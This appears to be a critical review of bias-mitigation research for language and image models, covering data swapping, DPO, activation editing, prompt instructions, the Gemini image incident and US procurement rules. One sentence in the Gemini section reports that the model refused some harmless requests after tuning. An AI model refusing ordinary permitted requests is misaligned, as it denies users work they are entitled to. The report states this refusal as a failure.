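Developers can try to remove bias at any stage, from the training data to the finished text. A lower bias score afterwards can mean that the model now describes women and men alike, or only that it no longer uses the words the test counts. For example, a model trained never to call women "warm" would score better on a word-list test even if the recommendation letters it writes still left out women's achievements. To tell the difference, researchers need to test the model on a task unlike its debiasing training, and few trials do this well.

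### Swapping gendered words in training data

One long-used method copies sentences from the training data, changes words such as "he" to "she" and "mother" to "father", and trains the model on both versions. Words like "engineer" then appear about equally often with male and female words.

In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) tested whether pronouns in the training data cause bias. They took early copies of the open model OLMo 2, picked jobs for which the model showed bias, reversed the stereotypical pronouns in every document that mentioned those jobs, and repeated a short stretch of training. They then had the model identify who "she" was in sentences such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design". After the swap, the model's accuracy depended less on whether the pronoun fitted the stereotype.

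This is good evidence that the pronouns are one cause. But the test measures the same link between pronouns and jobs that the researchers edited, and they changed only an early part of training. The result doesn't show whether a finished model would write fairer reference letters.

Swapping gendered words is harder in ordinary text than in tidy examples because some swaps make a sentence false, such as changing "she" to "he" in a sentence about a pregnancy. In a trial reported in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues, 2025), one person checked 100 sentences and found that simple swapping had handled 40% of them correctly. A version that used a language model to check grammar and facts handled 77% correctly. It changed fewer than half as many sentences, yet it cut the imbalance between women and men in the data by 63%, compared with 44% for simple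 swapping.

The team then trained three open models, with up to 8 billion parameters, on the edited text. These models looked less biased than the originals on several tests, but much of the advantage disappeared when they were compared with copies trained on unedited text. On one test, the copy of Llama 3.1 8B trained on unedited text scored better than any of the copies trained on edited text. Many earlier trials left out this comparison, so some of their gains may have come from the extra training rather than the debiasing.

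The extra training also lowered the two Llama models' scores on a test of common-sense reasoning, by 3.5 and 6.4 percentage points. When the models completed sentences such as "The nurse is a", careful swapping reduced the male skew for stereotypically male jobs but increased the female skew for stereotypically female ones. This would happen if the models had simply learned to write about women more often.

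Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, tried to debias a model with less damage to its language ability. After swapping the gendered words, they used Llama 3 to add natural context to each sentence, then discarded the 30% that were most ambiguous to the target model. They tested the result with StereoSet, which offers a stereotypical, an anti-stereotypical and a meaningless way to complete a text. The stereotype score is the percentage of cases in which the model chooses the stereotypical completion over the anti-stereotypical one, and the language score is the percentage in which it chooses a meaningful completion over the meaningless one.

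| Model and treatment | Stereotype score (ideal 50) | Language score (ideal 100) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, untreated | 63.2 | 77.5 |
| GPT-2, simple swapping | 57.3 | 69.6 |
| GPT-2, swapping with context | 56.1 | 75.3 |
| BERT, untreated | 60.0 | 79.9 |
| BERT, simple swapping | 58.6 | 68.4 |
| BERT, swapping with context | 57.8 | 78.7 |
| BERT, gender signal removed | 49.2 | 50.3 |

Adding context preserved most of the models' language ability. A stereotype score is meaningless on its own, because a model that chooses at random shows no stereotypes. The older method in the last row brought the stereotype score close to the ideal, but its language score of 50.3 means that the model could barely tell sensible text from nonsense.

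The context method's advantage mostly disappeared on tests that resemble real tasks, such as predicting someone's occupation from a biography. It beat simple swapping on one such test for BERT and otherwise matched it. The largest model in the trial had about 1 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about current chatbots.

### Supervised fine-tuning against preference training

Supervised fine-tuning trains a finished model to imitate examples of the desired text. Preference training instead shows it two answers to the same prompt and rewards it for favouring the better one. The most common version, direct preference optimization (DPO), minimises this loss, which *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) applies to gender:

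loss = −log σ(β[log(π(y⁺|x) ÷ π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) ÷ π₀(y⁻|x))])

Here *x* is the prompt, *y⁺* the preferred answer and *y⁻* the rejected one. π is the probability of an answer under the model being trained, and π₀ is its probability under a frozen copy of the original model. The constant β sets the strength of the training, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more probable relative to the rejected one.

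Mahesh (2025), in *Compositional Bias Control in Large Language Models*, compared how well the two methods balance agentic and communal wording. The models had to complete "The [occupation] was" in 8 to 15 words for 20 occupations. A sentence passed if it contained at least one of ten agentic words, such as "ambitious", and at least one of ten communal words, such as "caring". The prompt didn't mention this rule.

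Mahesh trained Llama 3.1 8B with supervised fine-tuning on 750 balanced sentences, and with direct preference optimization (DPO) on 750 pairs of balanced and unbalanced sentences. A third method removed the gender signal from the model's internal representations, and a fourth forced GPT-2 to include the required words. The table's last column gives perplexity, which measures how poorly another language model predicts the text. Lower scores usually mean smoother writing.

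| Method | Sentences that passed | Word pairs used, out of 100 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 99.87% | 100 | 68 |
| DPO | 4.5% | 24 | 77 |
| Gender signal removed | 0.09% | 4 | 34 |
| Forced words (GPT-2) | 100% | 13 | 30 |
| GPT-4o, untreated | 0% | 0 | about 65 |

Mahesh argues that DPO failed because it trains the model to rank balanced sentences above unbalanced ones but doesn't require it to produce them. Suppose training lowers the probability of a balanced sentence from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, and that of an unbalanced one from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. The loss falls because the model now prefers the balanced sentence by five to one, even though it produces that sentence half as often as before. After DPO, 66% of the model's sentences contained none of the 20 words.

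This explains how DPO can fail, but it doesn't show that DPO must fail. Mahesh concludes that preference training in general cannot teach a model to combine two qualities, but one run on 750 pairs is too little evidence for that. The DPO run used a learning rate a quarter as high as the supervised run's. It also started from a model that had not been trained on the balanced sentences, whereas developers often do supervised fine-tuning before preference training. A test of that sequence would be more informative.

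Supervised fine-tuning also succeeded more narrowly than its 99.87% pass rate suggests. Mahesh built the training sentences from 18 templates and the same 20 words that the test counted. The model did pass on occupations it had not trained on. Only about 20 of its 15,000 sentences failed, so even if all of these were about the five held-out jobs, more than 99% of the sentences about those jobs passed. But it used the 20 words almost equally often, as if it were filling in the templates at random. The test doesn't check whether a description makes sense, so a sentence that calls a pharmacist "adventurous and loyal" passes regardless.

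The trial also did not compare text about women with text about men. A model could put one agentic and one communal word in every sentence and still call men "dominant" and women "confident". To test whether the training reduces gender bias, researchers would need to have the same model write reference letters for men and women and measure the agency gap between them.

Other studies found better results for preference training. In *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2024), DPO with only about 1,100 pairs reduced bias on three tests in two of the four models. OpenAI's study of users' names, which used real requests, also found far less bias after reinforcement learning. *BiasGRPO* (2026) attributes part of the difference between DPO and reinforcement learning to the source of the answers. DPO uses a fixed set, whereas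 reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers. The latter approach often generalises better but can make training unstable.

Training against one bias can also make others worse. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) measured the effect with a score that combines StereoSet's two:

ICAT = language score × min(stereotype score, 100 − stereotype score) ÷ 50

A perfect model scores 100. On average, treatments aimed at racial bias lowered this score by 1.70 points on race and 3.20 on professions. Treatments aimed at bias about professions lowered it by 3.16 on professions, so their net effect was harmful even in the category they targeted.

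### Changing internal activations

While a model reads and writes, it represents text as lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can look for a direction *u* in these numbers that separates female from male examples, and then remove it from each activation *v*:

*v*′ = *v* − (*v* · *u*)*u*

This method needs no retraining, but it may remove more than gender. Mahesh reports that it removed nearly all descriptive words, with 95% of sentences containing none of the 20. It may have removed fewer than Mahesh reports, because untreated GPT-4o also used none of them in 87% of its sentences, and Mahesh did not test Llama 3.1 8B untreated.

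A related technique, activation steering, adds a direction instead of removing one. The sample outputs in *Activation Steering for Bias Mitigation* (2025) are poor, although the paper presents them as a clear success. The steered model continued "Women are not suitable for" with "recruiting Afghan, but a lot of men would be". It continued "Men should always be the ones who" by saying that women should let the men start, which is still a stereotype.

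The best results come from trials on hiring decisions. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found that simple instructions against bias stopped working when prompts included realistic details, such as a company's name, a description of its culture or an order to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12% between groups in models including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet. Neutralising the directions that represent race and gender inside a model reduced bias in every scenario tested.

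This test is stronger than most because the method kept working when the details changed. It doesn't show that the models would describe women and men alike, since the outcome measured was an interview, not a text. Only the developer of a commercial model such as GPT-4o could use the method on it, because customers can't edit the model's activations.

### Instructions in the prompt

Instructing the model is the easiest remedy, and in the German trial described earlier it made more answers neutral or inclusive. Reducing a difference between texts about women and texts about men is harder, because the model writes each text without another to compare it with.

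Wan and Chang added a sentence to their prompts telling the model to show no bias in agency across gender or race. The next table gives the size of the agency gap before and after the sentence was added, in percentage points and regardless of direction. The figures come from the published variances, so the starting values differ slightly from those given earlier.

| Model | Biographies | Professor reviews | Reference letters |
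|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 4.4 → 3.8 | 3.3 → 2.8 | 4.7 → 1.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 5.5 → 3.1 | 4.3 → 7.8 | 5.4 → 5.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.3 → 4.2 | 5.8 → 2.3 | 4.7 → 3.4 |

Wan and Chang conclude that debiasing instructions often make bias worse. The gender gap narrowed in seven of the nine cases, so their conclusion depends largely on the results for race. In GPT-3.5's reference letters, the gender gap nearly closed while the variance between racial groups rose from 8 to 51.

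The instruction could also overcorrect. With it, GPT-3.5's reviews of white professors went from favouring men by 2.8 points to favouring women by 8.4. These models are now old, but *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar result in a hiring test. Neither of its two instructions consistently reduced bias, though both worked best on pay, where the models had favoured men.

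### Rewriting the finished text

A separate model can also edit a finished text. *Detection, Classification, and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) uses DPO to train a model to remove gender bias from a sentence while keeping its meaning. *LoRA for Gender-Inclusive Rewriting and Activation Steering for Counter-Narrative Generation* (2026) describes a system by Muthusamy Chinnan and colleagues that looks up examples of inclusive writing, reasons about the text and revises it in two passes. Gender bias was lower afterwards in both human and automatic ratings.

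Such an editing tool can replace a stereotyped word, but it can't restore a fact that the first model left out. It would need the original care notes to correct a vague phrase like Gemma's "health complications". Making the text neutral may also hide women instead of describing them fairly. Removing a user's name from a request doesn't remove the user's writing style, which models also respond to.

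Developers could instead generate many texts and keep only the balanced ones, but this works only if the model sometimes writes balanced texts. In Mahesh's trial, the untreated models never combined an agentic and a communal word, so a filter would have had nothing to select.

### Carrying debiasing from English to other languages

Most debiasing data is in English, so developers would save a lot of work if its effects carried over to other languages. Neplenbroek and colleagues trained four models, including Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, on English text only and tested them in up to 20 languages. Supervised fine-tuning on 95,000 sentences reduced bias in nearly every case. DPO worked in the two Aya models, which were built to be multilingual, but it was less effective in other languages than in English.

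Transfer tended to be better for languages related to English, such as French and German, and worse for those with less training data, such as Maltese and Catalan. Spanish also benefited little on one test, despite being widely used and related to English. The amount of training data in a language predicted how well the removal of toxic text transferred, but its link to how well debiasing transferred was significant in only one model.

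Supervised fine-tuning made the models much worse in the other languages. They answered questions less accurately, wrote less varied text and replied in the wrong language more often. DPO made the Aya models' writing less fluent but more varied. In a related experiment on toxic text, Llama 3.1 stopped giving a toxic answer to a German prompt but no longer replied in German.

Two of the three bias tests could not have detected a model replying in the wrong language, because they compare the probabilities it gives to two ready-made sentences. A model can therefore improve its German score even if it now answers German prompts in English. The tests were also mostly translated from English, so they may miss local stereotypes.

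Peng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Multilingual LLMs in Cross-lingual Latent Space*, found that debiasing methods applied directly to a model's activations transferred poorly between languages. They used translated TED talks to train a converter that gives sentences with the same meaning similar numbers in every language, and removed the bias from those numbers instead. This improved both the debiasing and its transfer between English, French, German and Dutch. The test was fairly easy because these four languages are closely related and have plenty of text available.

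### Differences that should stay

Removing every difference between groups can make a model's output wrong. A care summary should mention a mastectomy, and a history of the American draft should say that it applied only to men. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 sets of fairness tests and found that a model could score perfectly on 32 of them by ignoring group differences.

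They wrote 16,000 multiple-choice questions to test whether models know when differences matter. In half of them, the right answer treats two groups differently. For example, a clothing shop that bans headwear may turn away an applicant in a baseball cap but generally has to accommodate a hijab. In the other half, the right answer treats both groups the same. Two scores summarise the results:

DiffAware = *A* ÷ (*A* + *B* + *C*)

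CtxtAware = *A* ÷ (*A* + *D* + *E*)

For questions where groups should be treated differently, *A* is the number of correct answers, *B* the number that pick the wrong group and *C* the number that treat the groups the same. For questions where both groups should be treated the same, *D* and *E* are the numbers of answers that pick one group or the other. If a model gets 600 of 1,000 "different" questions right and wrongly picks a group in 200 of 1,000 "same" questions, its DiffAware is 0.60 and its CtxtAware is 600 ÷ 800 = 0.75. A model that always picked the group a stereotype suggests could have a perfect DiffAware, but its CtxtAware would be 0.50.

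GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B scored at least 0.95 on older fairness tests but rarely above 0.75 on the newer ones. More capable models had higher CtxtAware scores but not higher DiffAware scores. Instructions to avoid bias lowered DiffAware in nearly every case. For example, one model correctly said that women were overrepresented in an occupation, but when told to be fair, it said that neither gender was. Instructions to notice differences raised DiffAware but lowered CtxtAware.

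Some of this is unsurprising, because one instruction told the model that using any protected characteristic was illegal. Half the questions also depend on contested values, such as whether employers should make a special effort to recruit Black Americans. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and let users choose the sets that fit their values. The factual questions are harder to dispute, and anti-bias instructions made models worse at most of those too.

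Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, argue that models can often recognise relevant differences but default to equal treatment because it is simpler. They had the model first decide whether group membership should matter in the case, and then answer the question. They tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, on the four value-based sets. The two-step method gave the highest DiffAware in 28 of 40 combinations of model and test, even though one of the competing prompts included examples from the test itself.

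The count of 28 covers only the DiffAware score, which a model can raise by answering that groups differ in every case. Correcting the model's mistakes in the first step also did not always improve its final answer. These questions openly ask which group should be treated differently, unlike a request to summarise a care record.

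## Trials of debiasing methods for images

The simplest way to vary who appears in generated images is to edit the prompt before it reaches the model. If a user asks for "a firefighter" and the target is half women, the system can add "female" to a random half of such requests and "male" to the rest. It can also add a phrase such as "from diverse racial groups" without specifying proportions. Either way, the developer needs a rule for when to edit prompts, and the best-known failure of image debiasing came from applying such a rule too widely.

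### DALL-E 2 and Gemini

ForkLog's *OpenAI reduces bias and enhances safety in DALL-E 2* reproduces a post of 18 July 2022 in which OpenAI said that DALL-E 2's pictures of people would better reflect the diversity of the world's population. According to OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, the system applied the change when a prompt described a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter". OpenAI did not explain in the statement how the technique worked, so the technique may not have added words to the prompt.

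In OpenAI's internal test, users were 12 times as likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. That ratio could mean a rise from 1% of users to 12%, or from 8% to 96%, and it doesn't measure how close the pictures came to the target. In an audit published the following year, Luccioni and colleagues still found mostly men in DALL-E 2's pictures of workers.

Google let its Gemini app generate pictures of people in early February 2024 and turned the feature off about three weeks later. Raghavan (2024), writing for Google, explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to have the same ethnicity. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model also became more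 cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

The next table shows where the first of these failures occurred. The first two prompts are Raghavan's examples.

| Prompt | What settles the person's appearance | Should the pictures vary? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone walking a dog | Nothing | Yes |
| A white veterinarian with a dog | The user's words | Not by race |
| An American Founding Father | History | No |

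A rule that only checks whether the prompt mentions race or gender handles the first two correctly. It treats the third as unspecified because the words "Founding Father" don't mention race, so it adds historically inaccurate variety. Gemini made the same mistake, though its mechanism may have been different, since Raghavan describes tuning rather than a word check.

### Diversity instructions and historical accuracy

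*The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measured this mistake in DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2. The researchers asked for pictures of groups of people in historical events, covering 600 cases about race and 156 about gender. Software sorted the faces into seven racial groups, and a picture scored a point for each group it correctly included or left out. The table converts the published percentages for DALL-E 3 into numbers of groups.

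| Prompt | Groups correct, out of 7 | Groups shown beyond the true number |
|---|---|---|
| No added instruction | 4.5 | 1.3 |
| "from diverse racial groups" | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Same instruction, with facts from Wikipedia | 4.8 | 1.0 |

The pictures were already inaccurate without the instruction, and adding it made them less accurate. DALL-E 3 rewrites prompts by default, which may have added variety even without the instruction. In the last row, a language model read Wikipedia passages about who took part in the event and then added that information to the prompt. This made the pictures more accurate than they were without the instruction.

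The paper's introduction gives a larger effect, a 182% rise in how far the pictures' diversity departed from the historical record. That figure averages increases of 50–63% for race and over 300% for gender, which started from a low base. The results for race are safer to rely on, because the gender results also need checking: all four scores for one instruction are identical for DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion.

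Looking up facts works only when a prompt has a factual answer. For the prompt "a firefighter", Wikipedia can provide workforce statistics, but someone still has to decide whether the images should match them.

### The US order on "woke AI"

President Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, signed on 23 July 2025 (Federal Register), used the Gemini pictures to argue for a change in federal purchasing. Without naming the model, it cites changes to the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings, and attributes them to training that put diversity, equity and inclusion ahead of accuracy. Google attributed them to a missing exception to its aim of variety. Adding that exception would leave the aim in place, whereas a developer who drops the aim altogether will also stop correcting the skew in pictures of firefighters.

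The order requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful on factual questions and ideologically neutral. Its description of DEI includes "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs". But vendors can meet the neutrality requirement by disclosing a model's instructions or other documentation, so a disclosed diversity rule would probably be easier to defend than a hidden one.

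Although the order's first example is about pictures, its binding rules cover only models that produce natural-language responses. In the implementing memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, Vought (2025) lets agencies decide whether to extend the rules to other models. For image tools, he asks them to use the guidance "where practicable" when deciding what documents to request. The boundary is unclear for systems such as GPT-4o, which generate pictures within a language model.

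The memo gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and it expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. Hickok (2026), in Lawfare, criticised it for letting vendors evaluate their own models and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

As of October 2026, agencies were still putting the order into effect. The General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for other agencies, issued a contract clause that took effect on 19 October. Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the clause mostly drops the term "unbiased AI principles" and asks contractors to make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factually. The government can also test a model for bias and suspend its use. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that a day later the Pentagon told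 its buyers that compliance with the White House directives was mandatory and gave them template contract language.

None of these documents specifies how often a picture of a firefighter should show a woman.

### Methods that act inside the model

Other methods change how the model turns a prompt into a picture. *Fair Diffusion* (2023) does this while the picture takes shape. At each step, an image generator usually makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, and then exaggerates the difference so that the picture follows the prompt closely. Fair Diffusion adds another push. In simplified form:

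prediction = *v*(nothing) + λ[*v*(prompt) − *v*(nothing)] + μ[*v*("female person") − *v*("male person")]

Here *v* is the model's prediction for the words in brackets, and λ and μ set the strength of each push. Reversing the sign of the last term pushes towards a man, so the system can choose the sign at random for each picture, in whatever proportion the developer wants. The extra predictions slow the method down. In a later test, *Strike a POSE* found that it took three to five times as long as ordinary generation.

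Fine-tuning changes the model permanently. Shen, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, treat fairness as the task of matching a target distribution. The training works roughly as follows:

1. The model draws a batch of *N* faces, and a classifier estimates the probabilities *pᵢ* that face *i* belongs to each group.
2. A program gives each face a target label *yᵢ*, so that the batch as a whole matches the target and as few faces as possible have to change.
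3. Training adjusts the model to reduce this loss:

loss = (1/*N*) Σ CE(*pᵢ*, *yᵢ*) + λ*D*

CE, or cross-entropy, is small when the classifier's prediction matches the target label. *D* measures how much the new pictures differ from the original model's, and λ sets the weight given to *D*. If eight of ten faces are men and the target is an even split, the program relabels as women the three male faces that would be easiest to change, according to the classifier. Shen and colleagues also trained a model toward an uneven target of 75% young and 25% old people, while balancing gender and race.

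The loss rewards images that the classifier labels as women, so training could add long hair or heavy makeup. The second term limits such changes but doesn't rule them out.

*Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, by Gandikota and colleagues, instead edits the associations stored in the model. In older image models, certain layers multiply the numbers that represent each word by a matrix, and the result guides the picture. The method calculates a new matrix that shifts "doctor" towards the groups the model draws too rarely, while keeping the results for a list of other words nearly the same. A formula gives the new matrix directly, so the developer doesn't have to retrain the model.

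Some of these early methods had large side effects that a developer would miss by checking only the balance of faces. *Fair Generation without Unfair Distortions* (2025) compared several on COCO-30K, a large set of general captions, using versions of Stable Diffusion. Fine-tuning for gender and race together lowered the score for how well pictures matched their captions from 26.31 to 25.72. Interpret Diffusion, which steers the model's internal activity, lowered it to 22.01. The distance, apparently between the new pictures and the original model's, was 2.85 for fine-tuning and 39.04 for Interpret Diffusion.

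### Trials on newer models

Newer models such as FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3 process text and image together in the same layers, so debiasing methods built for the older design often don't work on them. *FairFlow* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared five methods on these two models. Each model generated six images for each of 100 occupations, using the prompt "a photo of a face of a [occupation]". DeepFace labelled the faces, a CLIP score measured how well each image matched the prompt, and MUSIQ, an automatic rating, measured image quality.

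The fairness score is 1 when all groups are equally common and 0 when only one appears. For gender, it equals twice the share of the rarer gender, so a set of six pictures with one woman and five men scores 0.33. The table shows the average of the results for gender, race and the two combined. Higher values are better in every column.

| Method | What it changes | FLUX.1: fairness | Prompt match | Quality | SD 3: fairness | Prompt match | Quality |
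|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.128 | 0.712 | 0.735 | 0.148 | 0.707 | 0.749 |
| Fair Diffusion | Added instructions | 0.344 | 0.680 | 0.741 | 0.523 | 0.574 | 0.488 |
| Weak Guidance | Numbers for the prompt | 0.342 | 0.666 | 0.730 | 0.327 | 0.695 | 0.745 |
| FairImagen | Numbers for the prompt | 0.223 | 0.705 | 0.728 | 0.188 | 0.684 | 0.718 |
| BiasNeuron | Selected neurons | 0.248 | 0.682 | 0.730 | 0.137 | 0.710 | 0.738 |
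| FairFlow | A few internal layers | 0.548 | 0.698 | 0.721 | 0.582 | 0.693 | 0.715 |

FairFlow learns the difference between a model's internal representations of prompts such as "male doctor" and "female doctor", then adds it to a few influential layers early in image generation. It had the best average fairness on both models, with small losses in prompt match and quality. Fair Diffusion was nearly as fair on average on Stable Diffusion 3, but its quality score fell by about a third. Chen and colleagues tested a version of Fair Diffusion that adds instructions to the prompt, so this result may not apply to the original method.

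FairFlow's gender scores of about 0.60 are better than they look. They are probably averages across occupations, since the unmodified FLUX.1 scored only 0.084, which would mean that one gender made up just 4% of the people if all the pictures had been pooled. With six pictures per occupation, a model that picked each person's gender by coin toss would average about 0.69, so FairFlow came fairly close to what random choice would achieve.

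However, the researchers who developed FairFlow also ran the trial, and they may have tuned FairFlow more carefully than its rivals. The basic test used only close-up faces, but Chen and colleagues also tried 50 scenes that were more complex, and FairFlow still had the best overall balance between fairness and picture quality.

Results for related methods vary between papers. FairImagen, which makes the prompt's embedding (its numerical representation) more neutral, brought little improvement to FLUX.1 here, although *FairImagen* (2025) shows that stronger settings produce more balanced pictures. *Embedding Arithmetic* (2026) also edits the prompt's embedding. It reports clear gains in gender variety on FLUX from its own method and every other method it tested, including for carpenters and judges. The two trials used different measures, so they can't show which method is better.

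### Balanced numbers and unequal pictures

These methods aim for the right number of women but don't address how the model draws them. *Strike a POSE* started four image generators from the same random noise and asked for a man and a woman in each of 20 occupations. In all four, men were more often shown doing the job, and women were more often idle or posing. Women also looked younger than men in 79 of the 80 combinations of occupation and generator. The average age gap ranged from 1.8 to 9.1 years across the generators.

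Image generators mostly settle a picture's layout in the first 10–20% of the drawing steps, so the researchers had each generator follow the average of its predictions for "man" and "woman" in the early steps, and only the requested gender after that. The table compares this with other methods. The second column gives the share of the original gap in pose, activity and objects that remained, after allowing for differences that also appear in portraits with no occupation. Where a range is given, it covers the results from the four generators.

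| Method | Gap remaining | Pictures with the requested gender | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added instruction | 82–86% | 97–100% | 1.0× |
| One fixed gender first, then the requested one | 55–63% | 76–82% | 1.0× |
| Fair Diffusion | 71–129% | 95–99% | 3–5× |
| Average of both genders first | 28–42% | 95–100% | 1.2× |

Following one gender first is risky because that gender often persists, so a request for a woman produces a man. A figure above 100% for Fair Diffusion means that the method created new differences at least as large as the old ones, for example by making the man pose instead. On Stable Diffusion 2, Fair Diffusion still got the best result on another of the study's measures, in which opposite differences cancel out.

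The abstract reports that the averaging method reduces the gap by 79–97%, but that figure comes from the measure in which differences can cancel out. On the stricter measure in the table, the reduction is 58–72%. The method works less well on details that form later. Differences in expression and clothing fell by only 13–28%, and the age gap by 29–40%.

### Why balanced faces do not add cultural knowledge

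All of these methods work only with what the model can already draw. The models that Friedrich and colleagues tested could draw female firefighters on request, so only the default needed changing. Rebalancing can't help a model that draws a bank when asked for the Ghanaian dish banku, because the model can't draw the dish. Similarly, changing the skin tone of wedding guests doesn't change the clothes, the food or the ceremony.

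Naming a country in the prompt can help when the model has learned something about the place, as in the 2023 study by Basu and colleagues, but it can also produce clichés. *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities* prompted DALL-E 3 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview for pictures of people of 206 nationalities doing everyday activities, and 28.4% of the pictures showed traditional dress, some of it impractical for the activity. Urman and colleagues showed that automatic prompt rewriting adds to the problem.

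The same study found that CLIP and two other automatic judges gave higher scores to pictures with traditional dress, one of these clichés, when the prompt named the country. The preference weakened or reversed when the researchers removed the country's name. A developer who used such scores to choose between debiasing methods could therefore pick one that produces more traditional dress.

*Improving Geo-diversity of Generated Images with Contextualized Vendi Score Guidance* (2024) cites earlier findings that naming a region in the prompt makes the objects in generated images less varied. Its method steers each new image away from those the model has already generated. This can make the images more varied, but not necessarily accurate.

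More detailed instructions do not always help either. In preliminary trials for *Exposing Blindspots*, requests to restyle a picture for another country did not produce noticeably more plausible results when they included details of period and setting.

### Descriptions and reference photographs

If an image generator hasn't learned what something looks like, a system can look it up. *Culture-TRIP* (2025) retrieves descriptions of a cultural item and uses a language model to work them into the prompt over several rounds. Other systems retrieve photographs and give them to the image generator along with the prompt.

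*SAVIER* (Thai, Khong and Le, 2026) compared the two on 50 Vietnamese concepts, such as water puppets and Cham towers. For each concept, a language model drafted a list of visible features from Wikipedia and a person checked it. Another model judged how many of the features each picture contained. The full SAVIER system also inspects the first picture and writes up to three corrections before drawing it again.

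| Input to the generator | SDXL: features present | Prompt match | FLUX.1: features present | Prompt match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 52.9% | 0.861 | 44.8% | 0.832 |
| With a description | 55.6% | 0.791 | 59.1% | 0.839 |
| With a description and photographs | 72.3% | – | 65.3% | – |
| With corrections too (SAVIER) | 69.6% | 0.805 | 67.3% | 0.833 |

Photographs improved accuracy on both generators, while the description alone helped much more on FLUX.1 than on SDXL. The corrections did not clearly change the number of features and took over a minute per picture, whereas using the photographs added only 7 to 10 seconds.

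Thai and colleagues conclude that SAVIER doesn't make pictures less faithful to the original prompt, but this holds only in comparison with the version that already has a description. Compared with the original prompt, SDXL's score fell from 0.861 to 0.805, apparently because of the added description.

Compared with the description alone, SAVIER lowered the feature score for 8 of the 50 concepts on SDXL and 10 on FLUX.1. The Cham tower improved on SDXL but became harder to recognise on FLUX.1, where the metal filter used for Vietnamese coffee also disappeared from the pictures. On FLUX.1, descriptions raised an automatic judge's score for how Chinese the pictures looked from 2.54 to 3.08 out of 5, while its score for how Vietnamese they looked stayed at 2.50.

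The trial shows that photographs can supply missing details. It doesn't show whether they also add clichés, because each system drew only one picture per prompt and no Vietnamese raters judged the results. If a system uses the same one or two photographs every time, its pictures of a house or a dress may all look alike. Using a larger and more varied set of photographs might avoid this, and researchers could test it by generating many pictures of the same concept.

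### Training on local pictures

*SCoFT* (2024) adds cultural knowledge to Stable Diffusion 1.4 by fine-tuning it on hand-picked captioned pictures in nine categories from six cultures. The training pushes the model's output towards these pictures and away from what the original model would have produced. Pushing it away from the original output helps the small set of new pictures counter what the model had already learned.

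Bayramli and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning on small, carefully chosen image collections made generated images more culturally relevant. They also cite Japanese Stable Diffusion, which used a large collection for one culture. This approach is hardest to use for the cultures that models depict worst, because those cultures often have the fewest suitable images.

Shi and colleagues report that their method made scenes, people and fine textures more faithful to the culture. They tested models with about 7,900 pictures from 15 regions, after experts had removed stereotyped and inaccurate ones. But their automatic test identifies which culture a picture belongs to, so the easiest way to pass is to include an obvious marker of that culture. A picture of an ordinary flat in Cairo might fail unless it included a view of the pyramids. Removing stereotypes from the reference pictures reduces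 this problem but doesn't solve it.

Local training also takes a lot of trial and error. The *Fanar 2.0* team, which built a set of Arabic AI models, tried more than 60 training configurations for the image generator. With one training algorithm, the model learned from the new pictures faster but produced less consistent results, so the team chose a steadier algorithm.

A locally built model can avoid some clichés. *Documenting Patterns of Exoticism of Marginalized Populations within Text-to-Image Generators* (2025) includes pictures from the Indian generator Kalaido.ai that show Indian men and women in everyday activities without exotic details. These pictures are only examples, so they don't show how often the model avoids such details or whether local training data made the difference.

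### Who could choose the target

At present the developer usually chooses the target distribution. In 2022 OpenAI chose the world's population, which would give a user in Finland a very different mix of firefighters from the one in a Finnish fire station. Researchers often leave the choice to whoever deploys their method. *FairGen* (2025) can match any distribution but does not address which one is fair, because the answer may depend on the use.

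Users could enter the proportion themselves. This suits someone who wants 20 pictures for a recruitment campaign, but it makes less sense for someone who wants only one, because a proportion appears only across many pictures. Users may also ask for the skew that debiasing is meant to remove. In *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?* (2025), many participants valued diversity, but they tended to expect familiar or stereotypical people unless they specified otherwise.

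A law could set target proportions, but the US order doesn't specify any and applies only to what the government buys. Lawmakers could more easily require accuracy where there is a factual answer, and disclosure of the rule used where there isn't. A fixed proportion would be harder to justify for a product used in many countries, since each country could demand a different one.

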